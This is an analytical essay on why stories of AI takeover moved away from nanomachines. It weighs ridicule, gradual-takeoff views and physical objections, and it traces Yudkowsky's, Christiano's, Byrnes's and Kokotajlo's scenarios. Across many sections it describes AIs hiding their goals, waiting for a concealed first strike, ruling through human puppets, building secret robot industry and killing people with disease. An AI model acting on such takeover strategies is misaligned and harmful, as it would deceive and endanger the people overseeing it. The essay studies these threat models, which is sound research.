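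None of the five descriptions mentioned nanotechnology. Carlier and his colleagues regretted the label "Superintelligence", because Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios. The survey is evidence that researchers had come to worry about more kinds of catastrophe by 2020, but it can't show whether they had changed their minds about nanomachines.

### Ridicule before 2018

A defender of the ridicule explanation can reply that people had reason to be embarrassed well before 2023. Drexler regretted "grey goo" in 2004, and people laughed at the idea of AI destroying humanity long before Christiano wrote about takeoff. Garfinkel gave some evidence of this when he told Lempel that many machine-learning researchers "bounce off" the classic arguments, partly because the thought experiments are so unrealistic. His example was an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which seizes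 the world's resources to do it. Researchers also found it suspicious that nobody could describe the danger in a way that seemed grounded in reality, as people can for pandemics or climate change. Garfinkel himself had felt uncomfortable with the deliberately silly examples, even when the argument convinced him.

An author who met this reaction in 2017 would have had a motive to write about corporate profits and police complaints instead of exotic machines, and the dates don't rule that out. But the same reaction would have given Carlsmith a reason to describe a specific, realistic catastrophe, and he instead left his list of methods open.

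Stigma that had existed since 2004 also doesn't explain why the stories changed when they did. Yudkowsky published the nanotechnology scenario in 2008 and Bostrom mentioned it in 2014, when the name "grey goo" was already notorious. The stigma would have had to matter more around 2017. Perhaps it did, because machine learning was becoming more successful and advocates increasingly needed to convince the people who worked on it. But Christiano had already described gradual loss of control without a weapon in 2014, so ridicule would have had to influence him before that. One can always suppose that it did, but the earlier the supposed influence, the harder it is to test, because there is no known nanotechnology story by Christiano from before the supposed change.

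The dates favour gradualism over ridicule as the explanation for Christiano, who had stated his views on takeoff publicly years before he wrote his catastrophe stories. For Carlsmith, the dates rule out the mockery of 2023 but can't distinguish between the remaining explanations, since he could have wanted an argument that didn't depend on a particular weapon in any year.

### Who people read after 2023

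The typical story could have kept changing after 2023 even if no author changed their mind, as long as more people read authors who had never relied on nanomachines and repeated their stories.

New researchers and money were entering the field. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that OpenAI has offered grants for research on aligning superhuman AI since 2023, and that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Newcomers never held the nanotechnology scenario, so they don't have to abandon it. Philosophers can learn about the danger from academic reviews such as *Artificial Intelligence* by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, which begins with the power-seeking argument and so doesn't depend on any particular weapon.

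Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, also made some of the older writing look dated. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah gave as one reason for his optimism that many classic arguments involve an AI whose goal can be separated from its model of the world. Garfinkel pointed out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* spends only about two paragraphs on using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to give an AI its goals. Christiano's 2019 stories, by contrast, are about what training rewards and which systems it produces, so a machine-learning student can connect them with familiar work. Deep learning can't be the whole explanation, because, as Garfinkel noted, machine learning had already largely overtaken older methods when *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

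A wider audience doesn't always prefer arguments that name no weapon. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in a survey by AI Impacts. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Readers like van Erven would push writers towards detailed stories of extinction by ordinary means, and away from arguments like Carlsmith's.

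Ridicule may still have influenced which authors newcomers chose to repeat, if some of them were afraid to mention nanobots at work.

### What a count of stories would need to show

A count of published scenarios could separate authors who changed their stories from a field that changed its authors. For each year, one would need to know what share of the stories each author wrote and how often that author used nanomachines. If *w* is an author's share of the stories and *p* is the fraction of his stories that use nanomachines, the share for the whole field is

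*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose writers like Yudkowsky produce 60% of the stories and use nanomachines in 80% of theirs, while nobody else uses them. Nanomachines then appear in 48% of all stories (0.6 × 0.8). If newcomers write so much that the first group produces only 10% of the stories, the share falls to 8%, although no writer has changed examples. The share would also fall to 8% if the first group still wrote 60% of the stories but used nanomachines in only about 13% of them. Ridicule that makes authors retreat predicts the second pattern, but a graph of the overall share would look the same in both cases.

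Anyone counting the stories would have to choose texts by a fixed rule, such as every scenario above a certain length in books and on named forums, because a selection of famous essays would overrepresent a few authors. They would also have to record the speed of takeoff separately from the weapon, and leave out passages that use nanomachines only as a measure of ability. To test for ridicule, they would need dates precise enough to compare each author's stories from before and after the author encountered it. They could also weight each story by its number of readers, since one popular book may matter more than fifty forum posts.

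Nobody appears to have published such a count. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* comes fairly close, because it lists people who have favourably discussed each argument, with dates. But it doesn't sort them by weapon. Bostrom (2014), Christiano (2021) and Yudkowsky (2024) all appear under the argument that AIs may be highly capable and have goals that conflict with ours, although they describe different catastrophes. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifesto-like texts by people who fear an AI catastrophe, people who want to speed AI up, and critics who focus on present harms. It uses texts chosen to represent each group, which is reasonable for comparing the groups but can't show how often a scenario appeared in a given year. Garfinkel said in 2020 that studying how the community's views had evolved would be a valuable project in its own right.

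## Whether a gradual takeoff makes nanotechnology unnecessary

Christiano expected gradual progress before he wrote his catastrophe stories, but that doesn't prove that this expectation led him to write them as he did. The takeoff explanation works only if a gradual takeoff leaves a storyteller with no use for nanomachines, and that depends on what purpose the machines served in earlier stories.

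### What nanomachines do in a sudden takeover

In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed this with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk. Tallinn gave some probability to what he called "slow motion doom". He thought an AI would try to maximise its chance of winning and would give little weight to winning quickly.

Yudkowsky replied that people would see nothing happening, either slowly or quickly, because the AI would hide every hostile act. It would wait while its chance of success rose from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. When waiting longer gained it almost nothing, its hidden machines would kill everyone within about a second. People might already be doomed a week earlier without knowing it. Even a very patient AI would have a reason to strike everywhere at once, because a visible attack would give somebody a chance to respond in a way it hadn't foreseen.

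Yudkowsky thought the AI would bother to kill people because they could build a rival AI. Tallinn wondered whether humans could use that threat to influence how the first AI behaved. Yudkowsky doubted it. He argued that a superintelligence would see through a bluff, and that people could not check whether it would keep a promise once they could no longer threaten it. He also thought nanotechnology would give it a great deal of "concealed-first-strike capability", so the threat would not deter it if it could kill people before they knew there was a conflict.

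The machines would also let the AI survive after it wins, because they would replace the industry that people run for it today. One commenter compared this to an army living off the land instead of depending on long supply lines.

A 2023 post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, adds two more advantages of nanotechnology. The first nanomachines would take weeks to build, and they would then multiply within days. They would also make better computers than chips, so the first AI could leave its data centres, which people can bomb or switch off, and increase its lead over rivals.

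### Robots in place of nanomachines

The post then retells the story without nanotechnology or superintelligence. In this version, an AI gains control of one country by manipulating people and cooperating with some of them, and rules through human puppets. It secretly builds robots that build more robots, then attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

The author separates three outcomes that are easy to confuse. An AI could kill everyone and destroy itself without any robots. It could also rule the world without robots by enslaving people to do the work. Only an AI that wants to rule a world without people needs an industry that runs without them. The author considers nanotechnology the best candidate for that industry, but not the only one.

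The author's stated reason for replacing nanotechnology with robots is that many people think nanotechnology and superintelligence are each improbable, and the combination seems even less likely. This reason is unrelated to takeoff, since a writer could want an argument that relies on fewer disputed claims whatever speed of takeoff they expected. The resulting robot story is slower than the nanotechnology one, though, and the author calls it a "slow takeover".

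The substitute has a weakness, which the author partly admits. The secret robot economy has to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, which the author guesses might take about a year, and the country is most exposed to attack during that time.

That looks too quick. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With the production methods of 2017 and no new technology, it could double its physical output roughly every year. Something that doubles every *T* years takes

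*T* × log₂ *N*

years to grow *N*-fold. A robot economy that starts at 1% of the size of the world's has to grow a hundredfold, which is about 6.6 doublings, or more than six years at Binder's rate. Machines that doubled every day would do it in a week. In a fast takeoff, then, robots can in principle give an AI its independence, but they take years to do it and are hard to hide. The nanomachines in Yudkowsky's story owe much of their value to their speed.

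A gradual takeoff removes most of this difficulty, because companies build the robots openly and for their own reasons, without an AI having to plot for them. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that runs day and night in place of workers who cost $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* makes the general point, informally, that in a slow takeoff everything is already very strange before there is any real danger of extinction.

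The author of the 2023 post saw this too. Looking for alternatives that would share nearly all the advantages of nanotechnology, the author could think of only two, and one was a takeover in a fully robotised world where every household owns a robot. (The other was programmable organisms, which the author counted as a kind of nanotechnology.)

The first strike also becomes easier. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI has to hide both its intentions and its weapons. If AIs already run the armies, factories and power stations, they can use weapons that people paid for and know about. They have to hide only their intentions, and perhaps agree on when to act. In Christiano's scenario, generals give an order and nobody carries it out, which disarms them without any new invention.

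Some gradual stories have no first strike. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that people could permanently lose control without any AI planning a takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and people have less power to make them do so. Losses in one area make losses in the others worse. For example, a company that no longer needs human workers may use its profits to lobby a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

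Binder describes part of the same mechanism when he warns that full automation could make every state like an oil state, whose rulers can ignore the population. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI has to become independent of human labour before it can safely attack, whereas in Kulveit's, ordinary businesses remove the need for human labour in pursuit of profit, and people lose their influence as a result. Adding nanomachines to Kulveit's story would only create one more industry in which people weren't needed.

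### A sudden takeoff without nanomachines

Readers can't infer an author's view of takeoff from whether a story mentions nanomachines, because some people who expect a fast takeoff think the AI wouldn't need them.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for a takeoff as sudden as any of Yudkowsky's. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's abrupt rise to superintelligence.) He expects it to come from a yet-undiscovered kind of AI that works more like the human brain, not from today's large language models. He guesses that this AI will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years. He thinks that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level version, and that a small group could build it in a world not wildly different from today's.

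Byrnes considers the objection that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. One reply is that takeoff could be gradual, with people spending decades building chips and robots before the AI turns on them. He thinks that reply is available, but he actually believes that AIs could kill everyone after very little preparation and then rebuild until they were running the world.

In an online exchange, a critic pressed him on this, arguing that the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that people stop mattering, rather than killing them. Without some technology that does away with supply chains, this automation takes time. If civilisation collapsed, the power grid would fail within days and the AI's computers would soon fail too.

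Byrnes ruled out exotic nanotechnology for the sake of argument. He asked the critic to imagine that everyone has died and one AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is left running on a chip attached to a solar panel. It controls two robots, which can assemble more robots from spare parts and scavenge more chips and panels, each pair of which can run another AI. Panels and chips can last for decades, so the AI has plenty of time to learn how to make new ones. The critic had assumed that the AI needed the grid, but conceded that such an AI could slowly and painfully rebuild the supply chains.

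The concession depended on the AI needing very little hardware, which is disputed. The critic expected the first dangerous AIs to need far more computing power than one chip, and so to depend on large data centres and the people who run them. But if Byrnes is right about the hardware, an AI can use existing equipment to get the independence that Yudkowsky's machines would give it. Byrnes expected the AI to kill people with disease, and to use people it had hired, bribed, tricked or threatened for tasks it couldn't do itself.

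Byrnes also knows that his view attracts ridicule. He reports that most alignment researchers find it hard to believe anyone ever took the sudden scenario seriously, and he replies, "Laugh all you want". He kept that scenario and argued that it doesn't require nanomachines, whereas someone trying only to sound respectable would have dropped the scenario.

### A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

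Nanomachines suit a story in which one AI overpowers everyone else. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that this could happen even in a gradual takeoff. He started from Christiano's own description of the future as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that at several points since the Industrial Revolution began, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years should give the same advantage as those 30 years if progress is 10 times faster, or about four months if it is 100 times faster.

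Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. A project could keep one by using everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, without having to out-invent the rest of the world. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

Christiano objected that a project which refused to trade its inventions would fall behind, because it needs chips, energy and other people's technology. Some months later, Kokotajlo noticed that his own argument had also confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals discover 10 a year, it is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead as its rivals speed up, the project has to hoard ideas faster and faster. Kokotajlo compared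 this to turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

He withdrew the argument but still thought a decisive lead was possible. To describe what he now expected, he imagined a company, probably controlled by AIs it had built or bought, taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He also thought the most likely catastrophe was a version of Christiano's second story, which he understood as AIs joining together to stage a coup. So although he gave a single project a good chance of dominating a gradual takeoff, his account did not need a new weapon, because the world already contained so much for that project to take over.

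### The four combinations

| | The AI uses nanomachines | The AI does without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin": hidden machines strike everywhere at once and serve as the AI's industry | Byrnes: people die of disease, and robots rebuild from scavenged parts |
| Gradual takeoff | No catastrophe story from the main authors discussed here | Christiano's "What failure looks like"; "Gradual Disempowerment"; Kokotajlo's company that takes over a government |

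The 2023 post about robotic infrastructure doesn't fit neatly into the table. In its scenario, one AI takes over a country before AI has changed much else, as in a fast takeoff, but the AI isn't superintelligent and needs about a year to build its robots.

A gradual takeoff can still end in advanced nanotechnology, so the empty cell is not a contradiction. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the growth of an AI-run economy into three phases. First AIs direct human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally factories build things atom by atom, which is the technology Drexler imagined. A hostile AI could wait for the third phase and use nanotechnology. But a catastrophe could also happen in the second phase, or even the first, so an author has no reason to delay it until the third.

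On Byrnes's view, a few years of gradual change would only delay the older nanotechnology story. He thinks that even if moderately clever AIs spread around the world for five years before superintelligence arrived, the superintelligence could still crush or outbid them all and "make crazy nanotech stuff". Adding more stages wouldn't help, because at least one step would be large enough to let the newest AI overwhelm everything that came before it.

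Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, people would build a weaker version of Byrnes's new kind of AI, probably combine it with language models, and run it on enormous computers. This repeats Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions, and it leads to the same disagreement about how big the steps between versions are.

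### Whether people would adapt in time

Part of Christiano's "more boring ways" objection was that earlier AIs might greatly advance human science before any AI could build nanomachines. Another critic of Yudkowsky developed this possibility in a 2024 discussion. He expected nanotechnology to arrive in small, predictable steps and spread through many companies and countries, instead of appearing suddenly in one laboratory run by an AI. He thought people would see the attacks coming and build defences along the way. He expected so much to change before anyone could build a working nanobot that he suggested people might by then be able to move their minds into computers, where no virus could kill them.

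The reply was that nobody has a theory of how much ability an AI gains from a given amount of investment, so nobody is entitled to assume small steps. Uncertainty about when jumps will come can make the future look smooth. Suppose an AI's ability will leap from 0 to 1 in one of the next ten years, with each year equally likely. The expected level rises by a tenth every year, but in each of the ten possible futures the whole rise happens at once. A forecaster who mistakes the average for a prediction will expect ten years of gradual warning that won't occur.

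Even without a sudden jump, society needs time to adapt, and a gradual takeoff may not last long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AIs able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, a weapon that would have appeared 20 years after its first signs would appear after two. Parliaments, safety regulators and builders probably won't work ten times faster, even if laboratories do. One critic who thought Byrnes's takeoff too sudden put his own "slower" estimate at roughly six months to a few years.

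Physical defences are also slow to build. Binder estimates that if AI able to do all human work arrived today, electricity generation would still take about four years to double, and robots would take several years to go from almost none to tens of millions. A takeoff that lasted 18 months would leave people without most of the defences they had planned.

Stories in which an AI takes over by ordinary means assume that automated factories and armies exist, and these take years to build, however clever the AIs are. If AI research speeds up much faster than construction does, a gradual takeoff could end with completely different software but much the same factories as today. A hostile AI would then lack most of the robots it needed. It would have to rely on human labour or on something that multiplies far faster than robots, so nanomachines would be useful to it for the same reason as in Yudkowsky's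 story.

How soon nanomachines might be available is largely a guess. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) quote Ajeya Cotra's prediction that AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally futuristic, a year or two after they begin inventing things much faster than people can. They find it quite plausible that AIs will improve that fast, but say almost nobody has worked out how hard the technology itself would be. They want researchers to take a particular technology and estimate how much sooner a large number of AIs with human abilities could build it, and how much sooner again if the AIs worked a hundred times faster. They know of only one public example of such work, which is about solar power. Without this work, critics who expect defences to come first and those who expect nanomachines first are both relying on intuition.

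### How strong the link is

How well gradualism explains the absence of nanomachines depends on what an author means by gradual. Under Christiano's economic test, with its four-year doubling, companies and governments have several years to put AI to work, and in his stories AIs already run factories, warehouses and armies. Those AIs don't need nanomachines, so gradualism explains the absence well. It explains much less if an author means only that a slightly worse AI will come first, perhaps by a few months, because the robots may not have been built by then.

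The link also doesn't hold in reverse, so a story without nanomachines is poor evidence that its author expects a gradual takeoff. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff and doesn't need nanomachines, and the 2023 post dropped them because readers found them improbable. The evidence has to come from what the author has written about takeoff, and Christiano has written a lot about it.

Gradualism also doesn't imply that nanomachines are impossible, or that an AI would decline to use them. Whether they can work depends on physics and chemistry, not on how fast AI progresses. A gradualist can consistently believe that AIs will take power with ordinary robots and build nanomachines the following year.

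## What writers who still expect a fast takeoff did with the example

Christiano had little reason to describe nanomachines because he expected weaker AIs to transform the world first. Writers who expect a fast takeoff don't have that reason, so they should have kept describing nanomachines if views about takeoff fully explained the shift. If they also turned to other weapons, something else influenced them, perhaps mockery or the objections of chemists and physicists.

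A writer can give up an example to different degrees. He may replace a word that puts readers off but keep the same story. He may lead with another weapon but still argue, when asked, that nanomachines are likely. Or he may decide that nanomachines wouldn't work. Yudkowsky's record after "AGI Ruin" is the best place to look for these changes because he was most closely associated with the story and answered his critics in public.

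### The physical objections

In April 2023 bhauth, a blogger who writes about chemistry, argued that worrying about grey goo was a waste of time. In the post, bhauth went through the ways nanobots are supposed to improve on living cells and tried to show that each was impossible, useless or already present in some organism.

One objection was that the parts of a dry machine would clump together, because the forces that make surfaces cling are proportionally much stronger at the scale of molecules. Cells avoid this because they are full of water. Another objection was that small things shake. Cells do their chemistry with enzymes, proteins that bend around the molecules they work on, and at ordinary temperatures enzymes move around too much for a rigid arm to use one as a precise tool. bhauth thought a nanobot would need enzymes anyway, and that its rigid arms would then be useful only for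 building more rigid arms. bhauth also asked how a machine with a diamond shell could copy itself, since nobody knows a gentle way to remove carbon atoms from a diamond once they are in place.

bhauth did not conclude that people were safe from AI. The post allows that a superintelligent AI might have other plausible ways to take over societies or kill most of humanity.

One reader replied that researchers had already simulated tools that would place carbon atoms without resembling enzymes. He also complained that bhauth made so many quick points that non-experts couldn't judge them. Another reader thought bhauth had ruled out changes one at a time, although an engineer could combine several that solved one another's problems. This reader suggested using organisms to do the multiplying and stiff machines to make whatever organisms can't, because some bacteria double in 20 minutes and a stiff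 machine would struggle to match that. The danger would remain, but part of Yudkowsky's story would not, because the thing that spreads would be an organism.

In September 2023 titotal, a physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale, published the fullest account of the experiments, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" referred indirectly to a real research programme called diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which aimed to build structures by using mechanical force to place reactive molecules. Freitas, who had earlier calculated the limits of grey goo, led the programme with Ralph Merkle from the early 2000s. They planned to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

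Nearly everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. In one simulation, a tool had to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraw. It failed four times out of five because the atoms tended to come away with the tool. titotal compared the task to laying bricks with glue on your hands. A later paper reported that the tool succeeded every time, which titotal found strange.

Only one team tried the work in a laboratory. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, joined after criticising the whole approach in a 2004 debate. He told titotal that his team had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed where it should. The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch, but did not place any atoms. titotal found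 hardly any work on the diamond approach published after 2013.

Moriarty told titotal that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon". titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever came, and pointed out that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected molecular nanotechnology no later than 2010.

This is good evidence that people were not close to building the machines, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could build. A reader of the LessWrong copy of titotal's post objected that it was mostly about what human researchers might achieve soon and covered AI only briefly at the end.

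### How fast an AI could do the research

Kokotajlo made the same objection in a comment to titotal. He accepted that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce such machines in our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. His "wild" guess was a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but about 5% for one made of diamondoid, because so many other materials might be good enough.

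titotal still thought the answer was no, while being more than 95% sure that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was physically possible. The difficulty was experiments. If an AI secretly hired people to run its laboratory, the work would go at a human pace. If it wanted to do without people, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people who only carried out instructions would not slow the AIs to a human pace. He also dropped the assumption of secrecy. With a million superintelligences and an obedient nation working for them, he thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps a couple of years.

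A simple formula shows how much depends on the experiments. Suppose a project would take people *T* years, that a fraction *f* of this time goes on physical processes that thinking can't hurry, and that AIs do everything else *k* times faster. The AIs then need

*T* × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) years.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky's later book with Soares, says that superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a project that would take people 30 years, including three years of waiting, would still take about three years. The AIs could finish in about a week, the time Yudkowsky guessed in 2008, only if the project involved no more than about six days of waiting.

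AIs could shorten the wait by running many experiments at once, or by replacing some with simulations. But titotal noted that good simulations in quantum chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Someone in another discussion said that many experiments need the product of an earlier one, and doubted that AI would speed up nanotechnology more than tenfold. In the formula, a tenfold limit means that about a tenth of the work is waiting. The supplement says that a superintelligence would have to run physical tests, but that they probably wouldn't hinder it much. Nobody has measured *f*, and these estimates of it lead to very different stories.

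titotal had another question about Kokotajlo's obedient nation. Some of its people would surely warn the rest of the world. If the AIs could control minds well enough to prevent that, why would they need nanotechnology? Kokotajlo had partly anticipated this. He had written in his first comment that if the research took ten years or longer, the AIs would probably have better ways of taking over. Later he added that they might build nanotechnology only after they had taken power.

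### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

Yudkowsky joined Kokotajlo's thread under titotal's post on 8 November 2023 and wrote that he had "mostly shifted" to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria. (Diamond is held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons.) He explained that the word "diamondoid" "causes people to panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways" for building diamond.

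He appears to have changed only the word, to avoid an objection that he thought missed the point. He said nothing to suggest that he now doubted the machines were possible. This is the closest thing in his record to a rhetorical retreat, but it is a poor example because he announced the change under his critic's own post. The objection was also technical. By his account, people worried that nobody knew how to make the machines, and he did not mention ridicule.

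The change began before titotal's investigation was published. Answering questions after his TED talk in April 2023, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI could build its own synthetic biology, and then whether it could go straight past that to "covalently bonded equivalents of biology". The investigation appeared five months later, so he can't have taken the phrase from it, though it may have encouraged him to keep using it.

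The new phrase also makes a weaker claim, because it doesn't commit him to diamond or anything like it. Kokotajlo guessed that a powerful nanofactory of some kind was ten times as likely as a diamondoid one. A writer with similar estimates would have good reason to drop the word "diamondoid" even if nobody had complained about it.

titotal thought the replacement was worse. Covalent bonds are the commonest bonds in organic chemistry, and every living bacterium is full of them, so the phrase did not separate the new machines from the old bacteria. Anyone who searched for it would find nothing useful. Kokotajlo asked whether Yudkowsky could simply say "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". titotal said that would be vastly better, because it reported what Yudkowsky believed without borrowing scientific terms. A critic who mainly wanted AI risk to sound respectable would hardly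 have recommended that wording.

### The argument about static cling

In December 2023 titotal published a second post, about a claim that Yudkowsky had been making in various forms for about 15 years. Yudkowsky said that proteins are held together by van der Waals forces, which he compared to static cling, and that better machines could use covalent bonds. titotal replied that a protein is a chain of smaller molecules joined by covalent bonds, and that weaker forces help the chain fold into its working shape. It is therefore false to say that proteins have weak forces instead of covalent bonds, though covalent bonds are indeed much stronger. titotal put them at hundreds of kilojoules per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds and between 0.4 and 4 for van der Waals forces.

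Yudkowsky replied at length that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. Diamond cuts flesh, he said, because flesh gives way where weak forces hold it together. He was trying to explain to a general audience that no mystical balance in nature makes living things soft, and that tougher molecular machinery could exist. He conceded that the explanation didn't work for bone, which has strong bonds but many fault lines. He also withdrew his statement that biology sticks to ionic bonds and static cling, because lignin, which makes wood strong, is a counterexample.

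titotal replied that simplifying for the public did not excuse false statements, and offered a two-sentence version that was accurate and no less alarming. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth replied that strength is not a single property. A large diamond withstands impact less well than some protein materials, and badly joined diamond crystals could crumble like sand. titotal added that enzymes are useful because they can bend and release what they hold. A protein engineer in the discussion was more sympathetic, agreeing that the static-cling comparison was literally wrong but saying it captured something people often overlook. The engineer expected a protein-like molecule whose shape depended on covalent bonds to work over a much wider range of temperatures.

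titotal was right about the sentences, and Yudkowsky was right that materials much tougher than folded protein exist. Neither point settles whether anyone could make a self-copying machine out of such a material, which is what his scenario needs.

The exchange is more useful as a record of what Yudkowsky believed. Eighteen months after "AGI Ruin", he repeated to readers who had just corrected his chemistry that a superintelligence could attack with tiny robots and that everyone on Earth might fall dead in the same second. He had changed his wording, but he still called this a lower bound and still led with the example.

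### Drexler's narrower claim

Yudkowsky had cited Drexler's *Engines of Creation* to support his claim about proteins. titotal checked the book and found no comparison of weak forces with covalent bonds. Drexler praised proteins for their versatility and saw custom-made protein machines as the first step towards nanotechnology.

By then Drexler had long been making more cautious claims than the ones people remembered. In a January 2015 conversation, he said his popular book had used a less conservative standard of proof and discussed more possibilities than *Nanosystems*, his technical one (Open Philanthropy, 2015). *Nanosystems* argued that a narrower range of manufacturing systems was feasible in principle, with fewer input materials and fewer uses.

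He also told Open Philanthropy that critics had misunderstood him. He called the idea of literally building things atom by atom a "technically inaccurate popularization". He did not use "atomically precise manufacturing" to mean a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, which covers the book chapter by chapter and adds a plan for experiments, similarly distinguishes Drexler's nanotechnology from the science-fiction swarm that devours everything.

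Drexler's narrower claim supports Yudkowsky less than their shared vocabulary suggests. A factory can depend on people for clean materials, power and repairs, but a machine that operates in the open air and copies itself from whatever it finds has to work without that help, so it could be impossible even if Drexler's factories worked. Someone could also think both kinds of machine are possible and still reject the scenario because the research would take too long. One commenter suggested that if Drexler rejected Yudkowsky's timetable for that reason, they disagreed about superintelligence, not nanotechnology. Another answered that Drexler was much more cautious than Yudkowsky about how quickly engineers finish projects, but couldn't cite a more definite statement by him.

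### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A reader who had followed Freitas and Merkle's research for years wrote that one of the best things about the book was that Yudkowsky had dropped exotic nanotechnology as a primary threat. That fairly describes the book's long illustrative story, in which the AI attacks people with a disease. The reader welcomed the change for technical reasons, saying that the diamond project had petered out and that an AI would probably find a much better route.

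Yudkowsky still believes in nanotechnology. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* discusses extremely small tools and machines at length and calls them one of the more impactful frontiers that AI is likely to explore. It adds that the book mentions kinesin, a protein that walks along fibres inside nerve cells, carrying cargo at up to 200 steps a second.

The staff of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, assembled the supplement, and MIRI says its longer discussions cover "background and details that weren't essential to the book". Yudkowsky and Soares thus still made the case for nanotechnology publicly, but in the supplement, where readers could accept their main argument without it. In "AGI Ruin", nanomachines had been the main illustration.

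The supplement also gives different evidence that such machines are possible. Yudkowsky had earlier relied on other people's analysis of machines that nobody had built. The supplement begins with machinery inside living things, such as the rotating motor that drives a bacterium through liquid. It then turns to algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre across that can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes inside them read genetic instructions and assemble proteins, and proteins can build other things, such as bone. Since self-copying machines of this sort already exist, no chemist can say they are impossible.

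To show that an engineer could do better, the supplement next explains why evolution leaves so much room for improvement. Evolution is slow. A mutation that raises an organism's reproductive success by 3%, which is a lot for one mutation, takes on average 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution is also bad at producing changes that help only in combination. If five genes are useful only together and each is present in a tenth of the population, one organism in 100,000 has all five. So evolution keeps awkward designs that an engineer would replace. For example, the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the whole neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up, a route of about 15 feet. Weak proteins are another example. A small change to a loosely folded protein often produces another working protein, so such designs can evolve step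 by step.

This is a better argument than the one about static cling, but the existence of algae shows only that machines as good as algae are possible. titotal agreed in 2023 that evolution had probably not found the best possible molecular machines. However, evolution has had more than three billion years of practical tests, and a better machine may take a long time to build. titotal thought that anyone in a hurry should start from biology and improve on it. An AI that did this would end up with something close to an engineered organism, and whether the story was about nanotechnology or disease would then be partly a matter of labelling.

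Several passages in the supplement match points that critics had made two years earlier. titotal had objected to Yudkowsky calling ribosomes "general assemblers", because they only link amino acids into proteins. The supplement calls them universal only for the building blocks of life, and explains that they make things like bone indirectly. It treats bone, lignin and keratin as exceptions to the weakness of living materials. It also says that diamond is stronger than wood mainly because its bonds are denser and more regular, not because each one is stronger. The supplement still uses "static cling" to describe what holds a folded protein in shape, but it no longer implies that living things lack strong bonds.

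### "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AIs take over AI research and superintelligence arrives within about a year. In the ending where the race between companies and countries continues, the AIs conceal their goals and make themselves indispensable to governments. For the next two years or so, people help them build a robot industry. The AIs then use disease to kill nearly everyone and drones to attack the survivors, but no molecular machines.

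In 2023, Kokotajlo publicly defended a 50% chance of a powerful nanofactory, so he had not dismissed nanofactories as impossible when he left them out of the 2025 scenario. He had also said that if the research was slow, AIs might have better ways to take over, and nanotechnology might come afterwards. The scenario is consistent with that view, and giving nanofactories only even odds was a good reason to write a takeover that doesn't need them.

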